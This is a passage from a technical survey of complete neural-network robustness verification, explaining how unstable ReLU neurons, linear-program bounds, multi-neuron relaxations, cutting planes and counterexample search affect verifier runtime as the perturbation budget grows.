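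The number of nodes explored is a stricter test than runtime, which also includes the time spent calculating bounds. Two networks have almost the same number of unstable neurons, 298 and 312, but the verifier explored 4,641 nodes per image on the first and 8 on the second. The second was trained to improve a bound based on a linear program, so that kind of relaxation is probably tight on it. The bounds on the first were too loose to rule out even one rival class. Its 4,641 nodes are about as many as a full search over 11 neurons would need, far fewer than the worst case for 298 neurons, which is more than 10^89 cases. The verifier reached the time limit on 16% of the images, so finishing every search would take more nodes.

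Comparing networks trained for different budgets gives a similar result. For four versions of the small convolutional network, each trained and tested at its own ε, the mean number of nodes rose steadily from 1.9 at ε = 0.1 to 57 at ε = 0.4. The number of unstable neurons changed much less, from 121 to 173, and was slightly lower at 0.2 than at 0.1. The mean time rose from 3.5 seconds at 0.1 to 7.3 seconds at 0.2, then fell to 5.1 seconds at 0.4. Runtime need not increase with the size of the search tree, because computing the bounds also takes time and queries beyond the critical radius can be quick.

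Troxell and colleagues tested the question on a broader scale. They describe each query by a "difficulty profile" of five quantities that do not depend on the verifier:

- the smallest margin found by sampling the box
- the gap between that margin and the bound from simple interval arithmetic, relative to the margin
- the share of neurons that are unstable
- the number of distinct gradients of the margin found in the box, on a logarithmic scale
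- the effective number of input directions to which the margin is sensitive

The last of these is the squared L1 norm of the gradient divided by its squared L2 norm, averaged over the sampled inputs. The ratio is 1 if only one coordinate matters and r if r coordinates matter equally. In the two-neuron network with both neurons on, the margin is 1.2 − 2x1, so the ratio is 1.

The researchers compared these quantities with timeouts on their own 225 instances and on two older benchmarks with 120 instances. The share of unstable neurons had little effect on the timeout rate when the margin was sensitive to few directions, probably because a few well-chosen splits then cover everything that affects the margin. In one family with close to zero effective directions, verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. On the older benchmarks, 16 fully connected MNIST instances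 stood out for interval gaps more than 200,000 times the margin. Seven convolutional instances each had more than 1,000 effective directions, and each was proved by at most two of the five tools.

These are associations, and many of the networks were designed to be difficult. For example, in the family with paired neurons, the unstable share, the interval gap and the number of directions all rise together, so we cannot attribute a timeout there to any one of them.

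A direct experiment would add unstable neurons to a network without changing what it computes. Troxell and colleagues describe a 2025 benchmark by Li and Nguyen that makes existing queries harder in this spirit, by destabilising ReLUs while preserving the correct answers. One way to do so uses the identity

z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z),

which holds for every z and every constant t. A neuron that is always on passes z through unchanged, so these two ReLUs can replace it. If t lies inside the range of z, both are unstable. The function, the true margin and the budget all stay the same. The relaxation does not, because each new ReLU brings its own triangle. An experiment of this kind therefore adds cases and loosens the bound at the same time, and a slowdown would not show that the number of cases alone was responsible.

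The number of unstable neurons limits how large the search can become, and it predicts difficulty better than network size does. Within that limit, the size of the search depends on how many unstable neurons add error near the worst points, how much of that error the proof can tolerate, and whether the branching rule selects the right neurons early.

### Removing unstable neurons during the search

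Each decision in the search restricts the inputs, which can make other neurons stable. Many verifiers make little use of this because recomputing the pre-activation bounds in every subproblem is too slow. They compute the bounds once for the whole box and keep them. Zhou and colleagues give an example with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, where a full recalculation can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

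Clip-and-Verify, part of α,β-CROWN, reuses linear expressions from bound propagation. For each neuron, these give upper and lower bounds on z that are linear functions of the input. If a subproblem assumes z ≤ 0, the lower bound must also be at most zero, which is a linear constraint on the input. The verifier uses this constraint to shrink the box, one coordinate at a time, and then evaluates the stored linear functions on the smaller box. In the example with three hidden layers, this takes 0.3 seconds.

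In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, the decision z1 ≤ 0 means that x1 + x2 ≤ −0.4. Since x2 is at least −0.5, x1 is at most 0.1, and by symmetry so is x2. On this smaller box, z2 ranges from 0.2 to 1.4 instead of from −0.2 to 1.8. Neuron 2 is therefore stable in this branch, so the verifier doesn't have to split it.

The lower bound on the margin provides another constraint. At ε = 0.5, the small network's starting relaxation gives this bound as 0.8 − 1.6x1 + 0.2x2. The proof is already complete wherever the bound is positive, so the verifier only has to check inputs where it is zero or negative. Those inputs all have x1 ≥ 0.4375 and x2 ≤ 0. Clipping the box to these ranges reduces the number of unstable neurons from two to zero. Both neurons are always on there, so the margin is exactly 1.2 − 2x1. Its minimum is 0.2, which proves the input robust without any splits.

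Relaxed clipping, the version just described, always keeps a box. Complete clipping applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected neurons, with multipliers like the β above. It is tighter but takes more computation per neuron. On two benchmarks where the verifier splits the input box, complete clipping cut the number of subproblems by 96% (from 142 million to 5.3 million on lsnc, a benchmark of controllers) and by 79% (on acasxu, the collision-avoidance benchmark). For networks where the verifier splits on activations, Zhou and colleagues report nearly 45% fewer subproblems on a vision transformer. Adding clipping to the same base verifier raised the number of proofs from 119 to 126 on one image benchmark and from 135 to 140 on another.

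Runtime usually fell by a smaller proportion than the number of subproblems. On lsnc, the total time fell from 115 to 84 seconds. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used in computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of subproblems but raised the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, because the extra work on each subproblem took more time than the smaller search saved.

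## Why do methods based on linear programs slow down even without branching?

Calculating bounds can take longer than the search that uses them. Tjeng and colleagues verified a small convolutional MNIST network at ε = 0.1, and the solver did no branching on more than 95% of the test images. An average image still took 3.52 seconds, 3.44 of which went to calculating pre-activation bounds. The verifier gets its tightest bounds from linear programs, and a larger budget makes these programs larger and more numerous.

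### How a linear program tightens a bound

A linear program keeps the dependencies between neurons that interval arithmetic ignores. To bound the pre-activation z of one neuron, the verifier collects the limits of the box, the weighted sums of all earlier layers, and the three triangle constraints of every earlier unstable neuron. A solver then minimizes z under these constraints to get the lower bound l, and solves a second program that maximizes z under the same constraints to get the upper bound u.

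The verifier works through the layers in order because it needs l and u for one layer before it can draw that layer's triangles. After the last hidden layer, it solves one more program per rival class to bound the margin. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (Roth, 2021) notes that the number of programs grows in proportion to the number of neurons, which can reach the millions in a deep network. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives the number of programs as two per neuron. *DCEmbed* (2026), which tests the procedure as a baseline for optimisation over trained networks, reports that the preparation can take substantial time even with a limit of 0.1 seconds per program.

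The extra work gives tighter bounds, as the two-neuron network from the previous sections shows. Suppose its output, 2.4 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), which was the margin before, is now the pre-activation z3 of a ReLU neuron in a second layer. The first two neurons output at most 0.4 + 2ε and 0.8 + 2ε, so intervals give z3 a lower bound of 1.2 − 4ε. The linear program gives 1.4 − 3ε for budgets of at least 0.2, and the true minimum is 1.2 − 2ε. The neuron therefore stays on until ε = 0.6, but intervals can prove this only up to ε = 0.3, and the linear program up to about 0.467.

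### Progressive tightening

Tjeng and colleagues avoid many of these linear programs by trying interval arithmetic first. For each neuron, the verifier uses intervals to compute an upper bound and stops if it is zero or negative, because the neuron is then always off. Otherwise it computes a lower bound and stops if that is zero or positive, because the neuron is then always on. If neither test succeeds, it repeats the two steps with linear programs, skipping the second if the first shows that the neuron is always off. Each neuron therefore needs zero, one or two linear programs.

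Once a neuron is shown to be stable, the verifier can stop tightening its bounds without losing precision, because tighter bounds would not change the linear function that replaces the neuron. The first layer needs no linear programs because its intervals are already exact.

For the neuron z3, the procedure runs as follows.

| ε | Interval lower bound | Linear programs solved | Triangles in each | Lower bound from the program | Result |
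|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0 | – | – | always on |
| 0.40 | −0.4 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | always on |
| 0.50 | −0.8 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 | unstable |

At ε = 0.5, the verifier solves two linear programs for z3 and still cannot determine whether the neuron is active or inactive. The tighter bounds make its triangle smaller, but every linear program in later layers must now include that triangle.

### More programs and larger programs

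A simple count shows how the two kinds of growth combine. Suppose a network has L hidden layers and intervals leave k neurons unstable in each. Every layer after the first needs up to 2k programs, and each program for layer i contains (i − 1)k triangles. If the programs stabilise no further neurons, the number of triangles over all the programs is

2k · k · (1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = k²L(L − 1).

For a network with five hidden layers, this gives:

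| Unstable neurons per layer | Programs | Triangles in the largest program | Triangles in all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160 | 80 | 8,000 |
| 40 | 320 | 160 | 32,000 |
| 80 | 640 | 320 | 128,000 |

Doubling the number of unstable neurons, k, doubles both the number of linear programs and the size of each one, so their total size quadruples. Larger programs usually take longer to solve, so the runtime should grow roughly with the square of k or faster. A verifier that skips the interval test and solves two programs for every neuron always solves the same number of programs, but they still get larger as the budget increases. In either case, the runtime grows much more slowly than the number of cases in a full search, which is 2^k.

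### What happens when the bounds ignore the budget

The runs with loose bounds in the previous section were part of a larger test in which Tjeng and colleagues removed one part of their method at a time. The full results, for the same network and budget, also show how long each version took to compute bounds. All times are means per image.

| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Solving (s) | Mean nodes | Median nodes | Timed out |
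|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.44 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Linear programs without trying intervals first | 7.66 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0 | 0% |
| Bounds for the whole input domain | 1.49 | 56.47 | 650 | 65 | 0.47% |
| −M and M in place of l and u | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 105 | 3.0% |

Without progressive tightening, computing the bounds took a little over twice as long. The search tree stayed the same size, as it should if stopping early loses no useful information.

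The third row shows the effect of reusing bounds. A bound that holds for every image with pixels between 0 and 1 holds for every test image and every budget, so the verifier needs to compute it only once. That calculation took 3,593 seconds, or 0.36 seconds per image over the 10,000 MNIST test images, and is not included in the table. Reuse cut the time for computing bounds by about 2 seconds per image but added 56 seconds of solving. The median number of nodes also rose from 0 to 65, so a few difficult images do not explain the whole increase.

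At ε = 0.1 the box is a tiny part of the input domain, and bounds for the whole domain leave far too many neurons unstable. The slowdown from reusing those bounds should shrink as ε grows, because the box fills more of the domain, until at ε = 1 the two sets of bounds are identical. But few images are still robust at such large budgets, so reuse would slow the verifier least when there is little robustness left to prove. The experiment covers one budget and one network, which was trained for that budget, so it cannot show at what budget reuse would begin to save time.

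In the last row, M is the larger of |l| and u. For a neuron with bounds −2 and 18, this change raises the upper line at z = 0 from 1.8 to 9. The extra error loosens the bounds in every later layer.

### Tightening only some of the neurons

Progressive tightening works well when intervals can show that most neurons are always active or always inactive, but on deeper networks without robust training they often cannot. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) describes an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 200 neurons. At ε = 0.015, intervals were too imprecise to help, and computing the bounds with linear programs took more than 20 minutes per image. If every neuron after the first hidden layer needs two linear programs, that makes 2,800 per image.

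Their verifier, RefineZono, is more selective. It computes approximate bounds layer by layer without a solver, and refines them for some neurons along the way. In the early layers of the fully connected MNIST networks, it uses mixed-integer programs, which treat each ReLU exactly. These become too slow in deeper layers, so it switches to linear programs there. It prioritizes neurons with wide intervals and large outgoing weights, and sets a time limit, one second per program on these networks. An interrupted mixed-integer program still yields a valid bound, because the solver maintains a proven limit on the optimum throughout its search.

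On the network with eight hidden layers, RefineZono proved 38% of the images robust in an average of 826 seconds. DeepPoly, a verifier that propagates linear bounds without a solver, proved 30% in 0.9 seconds. On a network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.02, RefineZono proved 67% in 194 seconds and DeepPoly proved 47% in 0.2 seconds.

RefineZono can run faster on a larger network with a larger budget if that network was trained to be robust. It took 193 seconds at ε = 0.2 on a robustly trained convolutional network with 34,688 neurons. With the same settings, it took 748 seconds at ε = 0.12 on another convolutional network with 3,604 neurons and no robust training. Singh, Gehr and colleagues explain that robust training leaves fewer neurons to refine and makes each one easier to refine.

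Reversing the priority order on the 200-neuron network, so that the supposedly least important neurons came first, hardly changed the average time, but the verifier failed on two images that it had previously proved robust. With fixed limits on the number of programs and the time for each, a harder query mainly reduces precision, because the running time can rise only as far as the limits allow.

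### Relaxing several neurons together

Even the best linear program with one triangle per neuron has limited precision, because each triangle ignores the other neurons in its layer. In the two-neuron network at ε = 0.5, write y1 and y2 for the outputs of the first two neurons. The triangles allow y1 + y2 to reach 2.5, which gives the lower bound of −0.1. In the real network, the sum of the two outputs always equals the largest of 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. Here z1 and z2 are at most 1.8, and z1 + z2 = 2x1 + 1.2 is at most 2.2. The constraint

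y1 + y2 ≤ 2.2

is therefore valid. Adding it to the linear program raises the bound from −0.1 to the true minimum, 0.2, without any branching.

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, developed a general way to find constraints that relate several neurons and built it into a verifier called kPoly. For a group of k neurons, kPoly first bounds the sums and differences of their pre-activations, including those that leave some neurons out. This gives 3^k − 1 constraints, or 8 for two neurons and 26 for three. kPoly then divides the region these constraints describe into 2^k pieces, one for each combination of on and off neurons, so that the outputs are linear within each piece. Finally, it computes the smallest convex set that contains all the pieces and adds the faces of this set to the linear program as new constraints.

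The number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of unstable neurons. If a larger budget raises the number of unstable neurons in a layer from 10 to 60, the number of pairs grows about 39-fold, from 45 to 1,770, and the number of groups of three grows about 285-fold, from 120 to 34,220.

No practical verifier uses all of these groups. kPoly divides each layer into separate blocks of k neurons, so the number of blocks grows in proportion to the number of neurons. It puts the neurons with the largest triangles together. For blocks of five, it approximates the joint constraints using the ten triples inside each block. On three of the nine test networks, kPoly set the block size to keep the whole run to at most 500 calculations on triples.

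*PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) allows groups to overlap but limits how much. It divides a layer into sets of neurons and selects triples within each set. A set of 100 neurons, for example, has 161,700 possible triples. If no two triples may share more than one neuron, each of the 4,950 pairs can appear in only one triple, so at most 1,650 triples remain. PRIMA also replaces the exact convex set with an approximation, which reduces the computation time for a group of four ReLU neurons from several minutes to less than 50 milliseconds.

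The next table compares the methods on the MNIST network with five hidden layers of 100 neurons at ε = 0.026. The network classified 960 of the first 1,000 test images correctly, and Müller and colleagues report that at most 842 could be robust.

| Verifier | Images proved robust | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.3 |
| RefineZono | 312 | 310 |
| kPoly | 441 | 307 |
| PRIMA | 510 | 159 |

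PRIMA ran on a different machine from the other three methods, so its runtime is only roughly comparable. Joint constraints still clearly improved precision on this network. kPoly verified 129 more images than RefineZono in about the same time, because the kind of constraint mattered as well as the number of linear programs. All three solver-based methods took hundreds of times as long as DeepPoly.

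Joint constraints can also take more time than they save. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) added them to the complete verifier Marabou in two ways. One version selected only two or three neurons from a single layer, while the other covered nearly all unstable neurons in consecutive groups. Both used the constraints only to compute the initial bounds, because repeating the calculation after every split would have been too slow. The test set had 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, most at ε = 0.02, with a time limit of 14,100 seconds.

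| Version of Marabou | Queries solved | Mean time of solved queries (s) |
|---|---|---|
| No joint constraints | 202 | 751 |
| Two or three selected neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

The selective version helped because a few well-placed constraints made the later search smaller. However, it was slower than plain Marabou on many easy queries, which Marabou already solved quickly. Full coverage did better on one network with softmax and multiplication layers, where it solved all 36 queries and the selective version solved 29.

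### The solver as a bottleneck

Once PRIMA had made the joint constraints quick to compute, solving the linear programs took most of the time. The solver ran on an ordinary processor, while the fastest bound propagation runs on graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out thousands of simple operations at once. This hardware difference makes a slowdown at larger budgets more noticeable in verifiers that use linear programs, but does not cause the slowdown.

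GPU solvers may narrow the gap. *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP* (2026) solves many bound-tightening programs from network verification at once on a GPU. Its solutions are approximate, so the method adds a small safety margin to each bound. For another kind of program, used to choose where to branch, the paper reports that one GPU is equivalent to 26 processor cores running perfectly in parallel.

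Slow linear programs can still be worthwhile if they are precise enough. *Fit-LRP* (2026) uses linear programming to optimise the final bounds for control systems, and reports that its method on a CPU can beat branch and bound on a GPU for the hardest instances. It leaves a GPU version to future work.

### Cutting planes

The constraint y1 + y2 ≤ 2.2 is a cutting plane, an extra linear constraint that removes part of a relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. General mixed-integer solvers produce cutting planes automatically, and an earlier method, GCP-CROWN, uses these in bound propagation. On large networks, the solver may not return any before the time limit.

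Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, obtain them from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the search has proved the case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With a = 1 for a neuron that is on and a = 0 for one that is off, this gives the constraint

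a1 + a3 ≥ 1,

which the verifier can use in every subproblem that is still open. Such a constraint may exclude real behaviour of the network, but only behaviour that the verifier has already proved safe.

A constraint like this often adds nothing in the same search tree. If the search split neuron 1 first, every subproblem in the other half of the tree already has neuron 1 on and so satisfies the constraint. BICCOS therefore drops the decisions that seem to have contributed least and checks whether the proof still holds. If neuron 3 being off is enough for the proof, the constraint becomes a3 = 1 and helps throughout the tree. BICCOS also runs several short searches with different first splits, since a constraint from one tree is valid in all the others.

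The gains were modest on the largest networks, which had 14 to 32 million parameters. On a benchmark based on small colour photographs in 100 classes, BICCOS proved 125 instances, while the same verifier proved 119 both without cutting planes and with cuts from a mixed-integer solver. On a second benchmark, BICCOS proved 140, compared with 135 without cuts and 134 with solver cuts. The improvement was clearer on one smaller CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255, where the verifier proved 47.5% of images without cuts, 49% with solver cuts and 54.5% with BICCOS. The mean time rose from 6.4 to 17.8 seconds, partly because it included harder images that the other versions failed to prove.

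### An exponential fit for feature neighbourhoods

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen also fitted a formula to the running times of their three analysers. Let δ be the size of the region, for example the most by which the brightness of an image may change. Once the region is large enough to trigger refinement steps, such as linear programs or repeated substitution of bounds, the time is approximately

t(δ) = c · exp(βδ),

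where c and β depend on the network, the analyser and the part of the region under test. With β = 0 the formula also covers the small regions and networks, where the time is nearly constant.

The analysers were GPUPoly, DeepZono and RefinePoly, run on several networks. Only RefinePoly solves linear programs, so the fit is not specific to methods that use them. It is also empirical and describes only runs that ended in a proof. The count of programs and triangles above gives growth that is polynomial in the number of unstable neurons, and over a limited range a steep polynomial can look much like an exponential. The fit is therefore useful for describing the measured range but weak for predicting times far beyond it.

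To cover a region of total length D with pieces of length δ, an analyser needs D/δ runs, so within that range the formula gives a total time of c · D · exp(βδ)/δ. This is lowest at δ = 1/β, provided the analyser can prove pieces of that length. If βD = 10, a single run over the whole region takes about 22,000c, while ten pieces take about 27c altogether.

VeeP, which Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built on this idea, estimates the best length for each piece from previous runs. In tests without a time limit, on one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as repeated halving and 10.2 times as fast as using equal pieces. Cutting works well here because brightness and saturation have only one dimension each, unlike a box with hundreds of independent pixels.

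## Does the runtime keep rising with the budget?

For a single input, a complete verifier's runtime usually rises up to the critical radius and falls beyond it. Well below that radius, the first lower bound is often enough for a proof. The search takes longest just below it, because the true margin is small and the verifier has to remove almost all of the relaxation error. Well above it, counterexamples are plentiful, and the verifier can stop as soon as it finds one. The fall in runtime therefore depends on how well the verifier searches for counterexamples, and may not happen if that search is weak.

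### Stopping at the first counterexample

The two-neuron network from the earlier sections has a critical radius of 0.6. At ε = 0.55, branch and bound needed five subproblems for a proof. At ε = 0.65, a single evaluation can end the search, because the corner (0.65, 0.65) is a counterexample. The pre-activations there are 1.7 and 0.8, so the margin is 2.4 − 1.7 − 0.8 = −0.1.

Counterexamples become easier to find as the budget grows. In this network, they are the inputs with x1 ≥ 0.6. They fill 0.8% of the box at ε = 0.61, 3.8% at 0.65 and 12.5% at 0.8, so random guessing would take about 122, 26 and 8 attempts on average. Guessing rarely works for images, where hundreds of pixels may have to change in the right directions at once, so practical attacks follow the gradient of the margin instead. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated steps that lower the margin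 and moves the input back into the box whenever a step leaves it. At the centre of the small network's box, raising x1 lowers the margin and changing x2 has no effect, so at ε = 0.65 a full first step leads to (0.65, 0), where the margin is −0.1.

A general mixed-integer solver, by contrast, accepts a solution only if every on/off variable is exactly 0 or 1. At ε = 0.65, its first relaxed solution is the point (0.65, −0.65), with neuron 1 half on (a = 0.5) and an output of 0.85 instead of the real network's 0.4. The real network also misclassifies this input, but the solver never runs the network on it. Unless a built-in heuristic finds a counterexample sooner, the solver has to split neuron 1 and then neuron 2, and reaches one in the third subproblem at the earliest. With hundreds of unstable neurons, this splitting can continue until the time limit.

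### Tighter upper bounds

The margin at any input in the box is an upper bound on the minimum margin, and a negative upper bound settles the query. PGD can miss counterexamples because it may stop at a point where no small step helps, even though the margin is lower elsewhere. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, look for better upper bounds with a nonlinear program. For each unstable neuron they write

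z = p − q, with p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0,

and use p as the neuron's output. At least one of p and q must be zero, so p equals ReLU(z) exactly. The half-on solution above would need p = 0.85 and q = 0.45, which the last condition forbids. In practice the solver tolerates a product of up to 0.00001.

The solver finds a local minimum, which may be higher than the global minimum, but its solution corresponds to a real input. E-Globe combines this upper bound with lower bounds from branch and bound. It stops when the upper bound is negative, the lower bound is positive, or the two are close enough.

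On 100 CIFAR-10 images and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the upper bound from Li, Kazi and colleagues' method was on average 0.003 away from the true minimum at ε = 0.03, compared with 0.204 for PGD. At ε = 0.01, the average distances were 0.0005 and 0.17. They also report that PGD gave a usable bound in only 42% and 21% of cases at these two budgets, compared with 100% for their method. This exaggerates the difference, because they count PGD as failing whenever it finds no counterexample, even if the input is robust and has none.

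PGD took about 0.002 seconds per image. The nonlinear program took up to 30 seconds on queries with fewer than about 180 unstable neurons, while a mixed-integer solver often reached its limit of 2,500 seconds. Unlike the mixed-integer solver, the nonlinear program gives only an upper bound, which cannot prove robustness. Below the critical radius, the verifier still has to raise the lower bound, so a better upper bound mainly shortens queries above that radius. The upper bound also takes longer to compute at larger budgets. On a small MNIST network, the mean time over ten images rose from 0.38 seconds at ε = 0.01 to 1.36 seconds at ε = 0.1.

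### Searching for the critical radius

A binary search for the critical radius leads to queries near that radius, which are the hardest to answer. With 200 candidate budgets spaced 0.002 apart, the search takes eight queries. The first three narrow the range to 25 candidates, so the other five all lie within 0.05 of the critical radius.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, ran this kind of search on 12 fully connected MNIST networks, with 200 budgets from 0.001 to 0.399. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out for each network the images it misclassified. They made 2,301 searches in total and limited each query to one hour of processor time.

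A single hard query can hold up an ordinary search for the full hour. To avoid this, the program runs k queries at a time, at budgets that divide the remaining range evenly. If one query ends in a proof, the program cancels those at smaller budgets, because the proof covers them too. If a query finds a counterexample, the program cancels those at larger budgets, where the same counterexample applies. The table compares values of k on the training images. The last two columns are totals over all searches.

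| Queries at once (k) | Queries per search | Processor time per search (s) | Elapsed time per search (s) | Timeouts | Memory failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 10,162 | 9,781 | 119 | 5,643 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 12,750 | 6,717 | 191 | 131 |
| 4 | 18.3 | 19,582 | 5,574 | 1,228 | 140 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 27,234 | 4,433 | 1,677 | 86 |
| 16 | 22.5 | 15,657 | 5,878 | 217 | 205 |

Of 107,495 queries, 3,432 timed out, 6,205 ran out of memory, and the program cancelled 37,013. The memory failures are a poor guide to the effect of the budget, because about 91% of them occurred with k = 1, where each query had the most memory available. The timeouts had little effect on the results. Every k led to the same lower bounds on the critical radius, and with k = 2 only 61 of the 2,301 searches had an unanswered query between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample.

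The gaps were wider for other networks. The next table gives the share of searches on test images with at least one unanswered query in that range, and the mean distance between the largest budget with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. The smallest possible distance is 0.002 for MNIST and about 0.004 for the traffic signs. The verifier was α,β-CROWN for all networks except the fully connected MNIST one.

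| Network | Training | Searches with a gap in the answers | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | ordinary | 5% | 0.002 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | on PGD attacks | 35% | 0.003 |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | ordinary | 63% | 0.010 |
| Fully connected, traffic signs | on PGD attacks | 85% | 0.029 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | ordinary | 78% | 0.016 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | on PGD attacks up to 0.3 | 100% | 0.036 |

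Bosman, Berger and colleagues attribute the many gaps to the difficulty of queries near the transition from robust to non-robust. Training on attacks made the fully connected MNIST network both more robust and harder to verify, raising the mean proven radius from 0.031 to 0.268 and multiplying the number of timeouts by 59. One likely reason for the extra timeouts is that the hardest queries now lie at larger budgets, where more neurons are unstable.

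### A solver without an attack

The 2026 warm-start study by Bosman, Liu and colleagues shows the effect of a weak search for counterexamples, since its general-purpose solver, SYMPHONY, has no built-in attack. The table shows, by network, the 798 queries from the study's search for the critical radius.

| Network | Proofs | Counterexamples | Errors | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | 104 | 10 | 2 | 144 |
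| mnist-net_256x2 | 118 | 26 | 1 | 138 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 192 |

Many timeouts occurred near the transition, but the solver also timed out on most of the queries that should have had a counterexample. On the last network, it found no counterexamples at any budget. In the 2025 searches, a network of the same name had a mean critical radius of about 0.07, and 16 of the first 20 budgets tried in the warm-start study are larger than that. This solver's runtime did not reliably decrease once the budget exceeded the critical radius.

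### Which results carry over to another budget

A search for the critical radius runs many nearly identical verification queries, so the verifier could save work by reusing earlier results. Whether reuse is valid depends on the direction in which the budget changes.

| Result at the old budget | At a smaller budget | At a larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of robustness | still valid | may fail |
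| Counterexample | valid if it lies in the smaller box | still valid |
| Pre-activation bounds, triangles and cutting planes | valid, but looser than necessary | may be wrong |
| Case without a counterexample | stays closed | may have to be reopened |
| Order of the splits | usable as a guide | usable as a guide |

The small network shows why the direction of the budget change matters. At ε = 0.5, splitting neuron 1 gave two cases, with relaxed margins of 1.1 − 1.9x1 − 0.1x2 and 1.5 − 0.9x1 + 0.9x2. Over a box of size ε, their minima are 1.1 − 2ε and 1.5 − 1.8ε. At ε = 0.48 these are 0.14 and about 0.64, both positive, so the verifier can reuse the old search tree to prove robustness at the smaller budget without any new splits.

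At ε = 0.54, the first formula still gives a positive value, 0.02, but the proof is invalid because the formula relies on a triangle for neuron 2 that covers pre-activations only up to 1.8, and they can now reach 1.88. With a triangle for the new range, the bound is −0.02. The input is robust at this budget, but the verifier has to split neuron 2 to prove it.

### Reusing the search tree

SYMPHONY can warm-start a query by reusing the search tree and cutting planes stored from the previous one. Bosman, Liu and colleagues paired queries on the same image that differed only in ε. They ran the smaller ε first when both queries were robust and the larger ε first when both were non-robust, so the first answer never implied the second.

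| Network | Old query | New query, from scratch | Pairs | Mean time from scratch (s) | Mean time with warm start (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-net | robust | robust | 968 | 538 | 16 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | robust | robust | 648 | 730 | 83 |
| mnist-net_256x4 | robust | robust | 164 | 503 | 21 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | not robust | not robust | 120 | 142 | 731 |
| mnist-net | robust | timed out | 30 | 3,600 | 877 |
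| mnist-net_256x4 | robust | timed out | 140 | 3,600 | 341 |
| mnist-net_256x2 | not robust | timed out | 21 | 3,600 | 512 |

For pairs of robust queries, the mean time fell by 89% to 97%. For pairs of non-robust queries, it rose fivefold, and 116 of the 120 pairs became slower. This may be because the solver has to work through a stored tree, whereas a fresh search may find a counterexample early. The non-robust queries were also fairly quick to begin with, so there was less time to save.

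The size of the gains is somewhat uncertain. The 968 pairs on the first network come from only 104 proofs, so the same queries appear many times. The last three rows seem to include only successes, because the solver answered every query in them even though the three networks had 474 timeouts between them. The tables report times and solver errors but not whether each warm-started answer matched the answer from scratch. This matters because a larger budget can invalidate old cutting planes and closed cases.

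Reused bounds may also explain only part of the speed-up. Starting from the tree stored for a different image at the same budget cut the time by 85% on average, and starting from the tree for a different network cut it by 64%, even though few of the old bounds apply there. The stored trees may have helped mainly by replacing poor early choices of where to split. If so, a verifier with better branching rules would gain less. Bosman, Liu and colleagues leave tests with α,β-CROWN to future work.

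### Reusing learned conflicts

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reuses only results certain to remain valid when the budget changes. Whenever the search rules out a case, the method records its combination of on and off neurons as a conflict, meaning that no counterexample has this combination. A conflict found at one budget holds at every smaller budget, because a smaller budget allows no new inputs.

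Suppose a search on the small network at ε = 0.65 finds a lower bound of 0.3 with neuron 1 off, so "neuron 1 off" is a conflict. At ε = 0.55, the verifier can set neuron 1 to on from the start and split only neuron 2, which reduces the number of subproblems from five to three.

In larger networks, a conflict usually involves several neurons. A satisfiability solver compares each new subproblem with the stored conflicts. It then either closes the subproblem at once or determines whether another neuron must be on or off.

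Binary search both raises and lowers the budget, so a query can reuse conflicts only from earlier queries with larger budgets. On the small network, a search between 0 and 1 would try 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and then 0.5625. The fourth query can reuse conflicts from the second and third, but not from the first. A good attack reduces the benefit of reuse, because a query that ends immediately with a counterexample produces no conflicts.

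Elsaleh and colleagues added the method to the verifier Marabou and searched for the critical radius of each of 1,000 MNIST test images to within 0.001. The mean time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of completed searches rose from 160 to 185. The average search recorded 107 conflicts, which closed a subproblem or fixed a neuron only about 8 times. The speed-up was proportionally larger in a task where the verifier repeatedly cut the input region into smaller pieces, with the time falling from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds. Each new query in that task lies inside an earlier one, so all of the earlier query's conflicts carry over.

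### Why average runtimes can mislead

A plot of mean runtime against ε can hide both the height and the position of the peak, partly because verifiers run under a time limit. In one experiment by Troxell and colleagues, described earlier, α,β-CROWN had a limit of 300 seconds per query as the edge of the box approached the decision boundary. The mean time of successful runs stayed between 6.6 and 7.9 seconds, which suggests no slowdown. With timeouts included, the mean rose from 7.9 seconds at ε = 0.015 to 66.7 at 0.019 and 249 at 0.0199.

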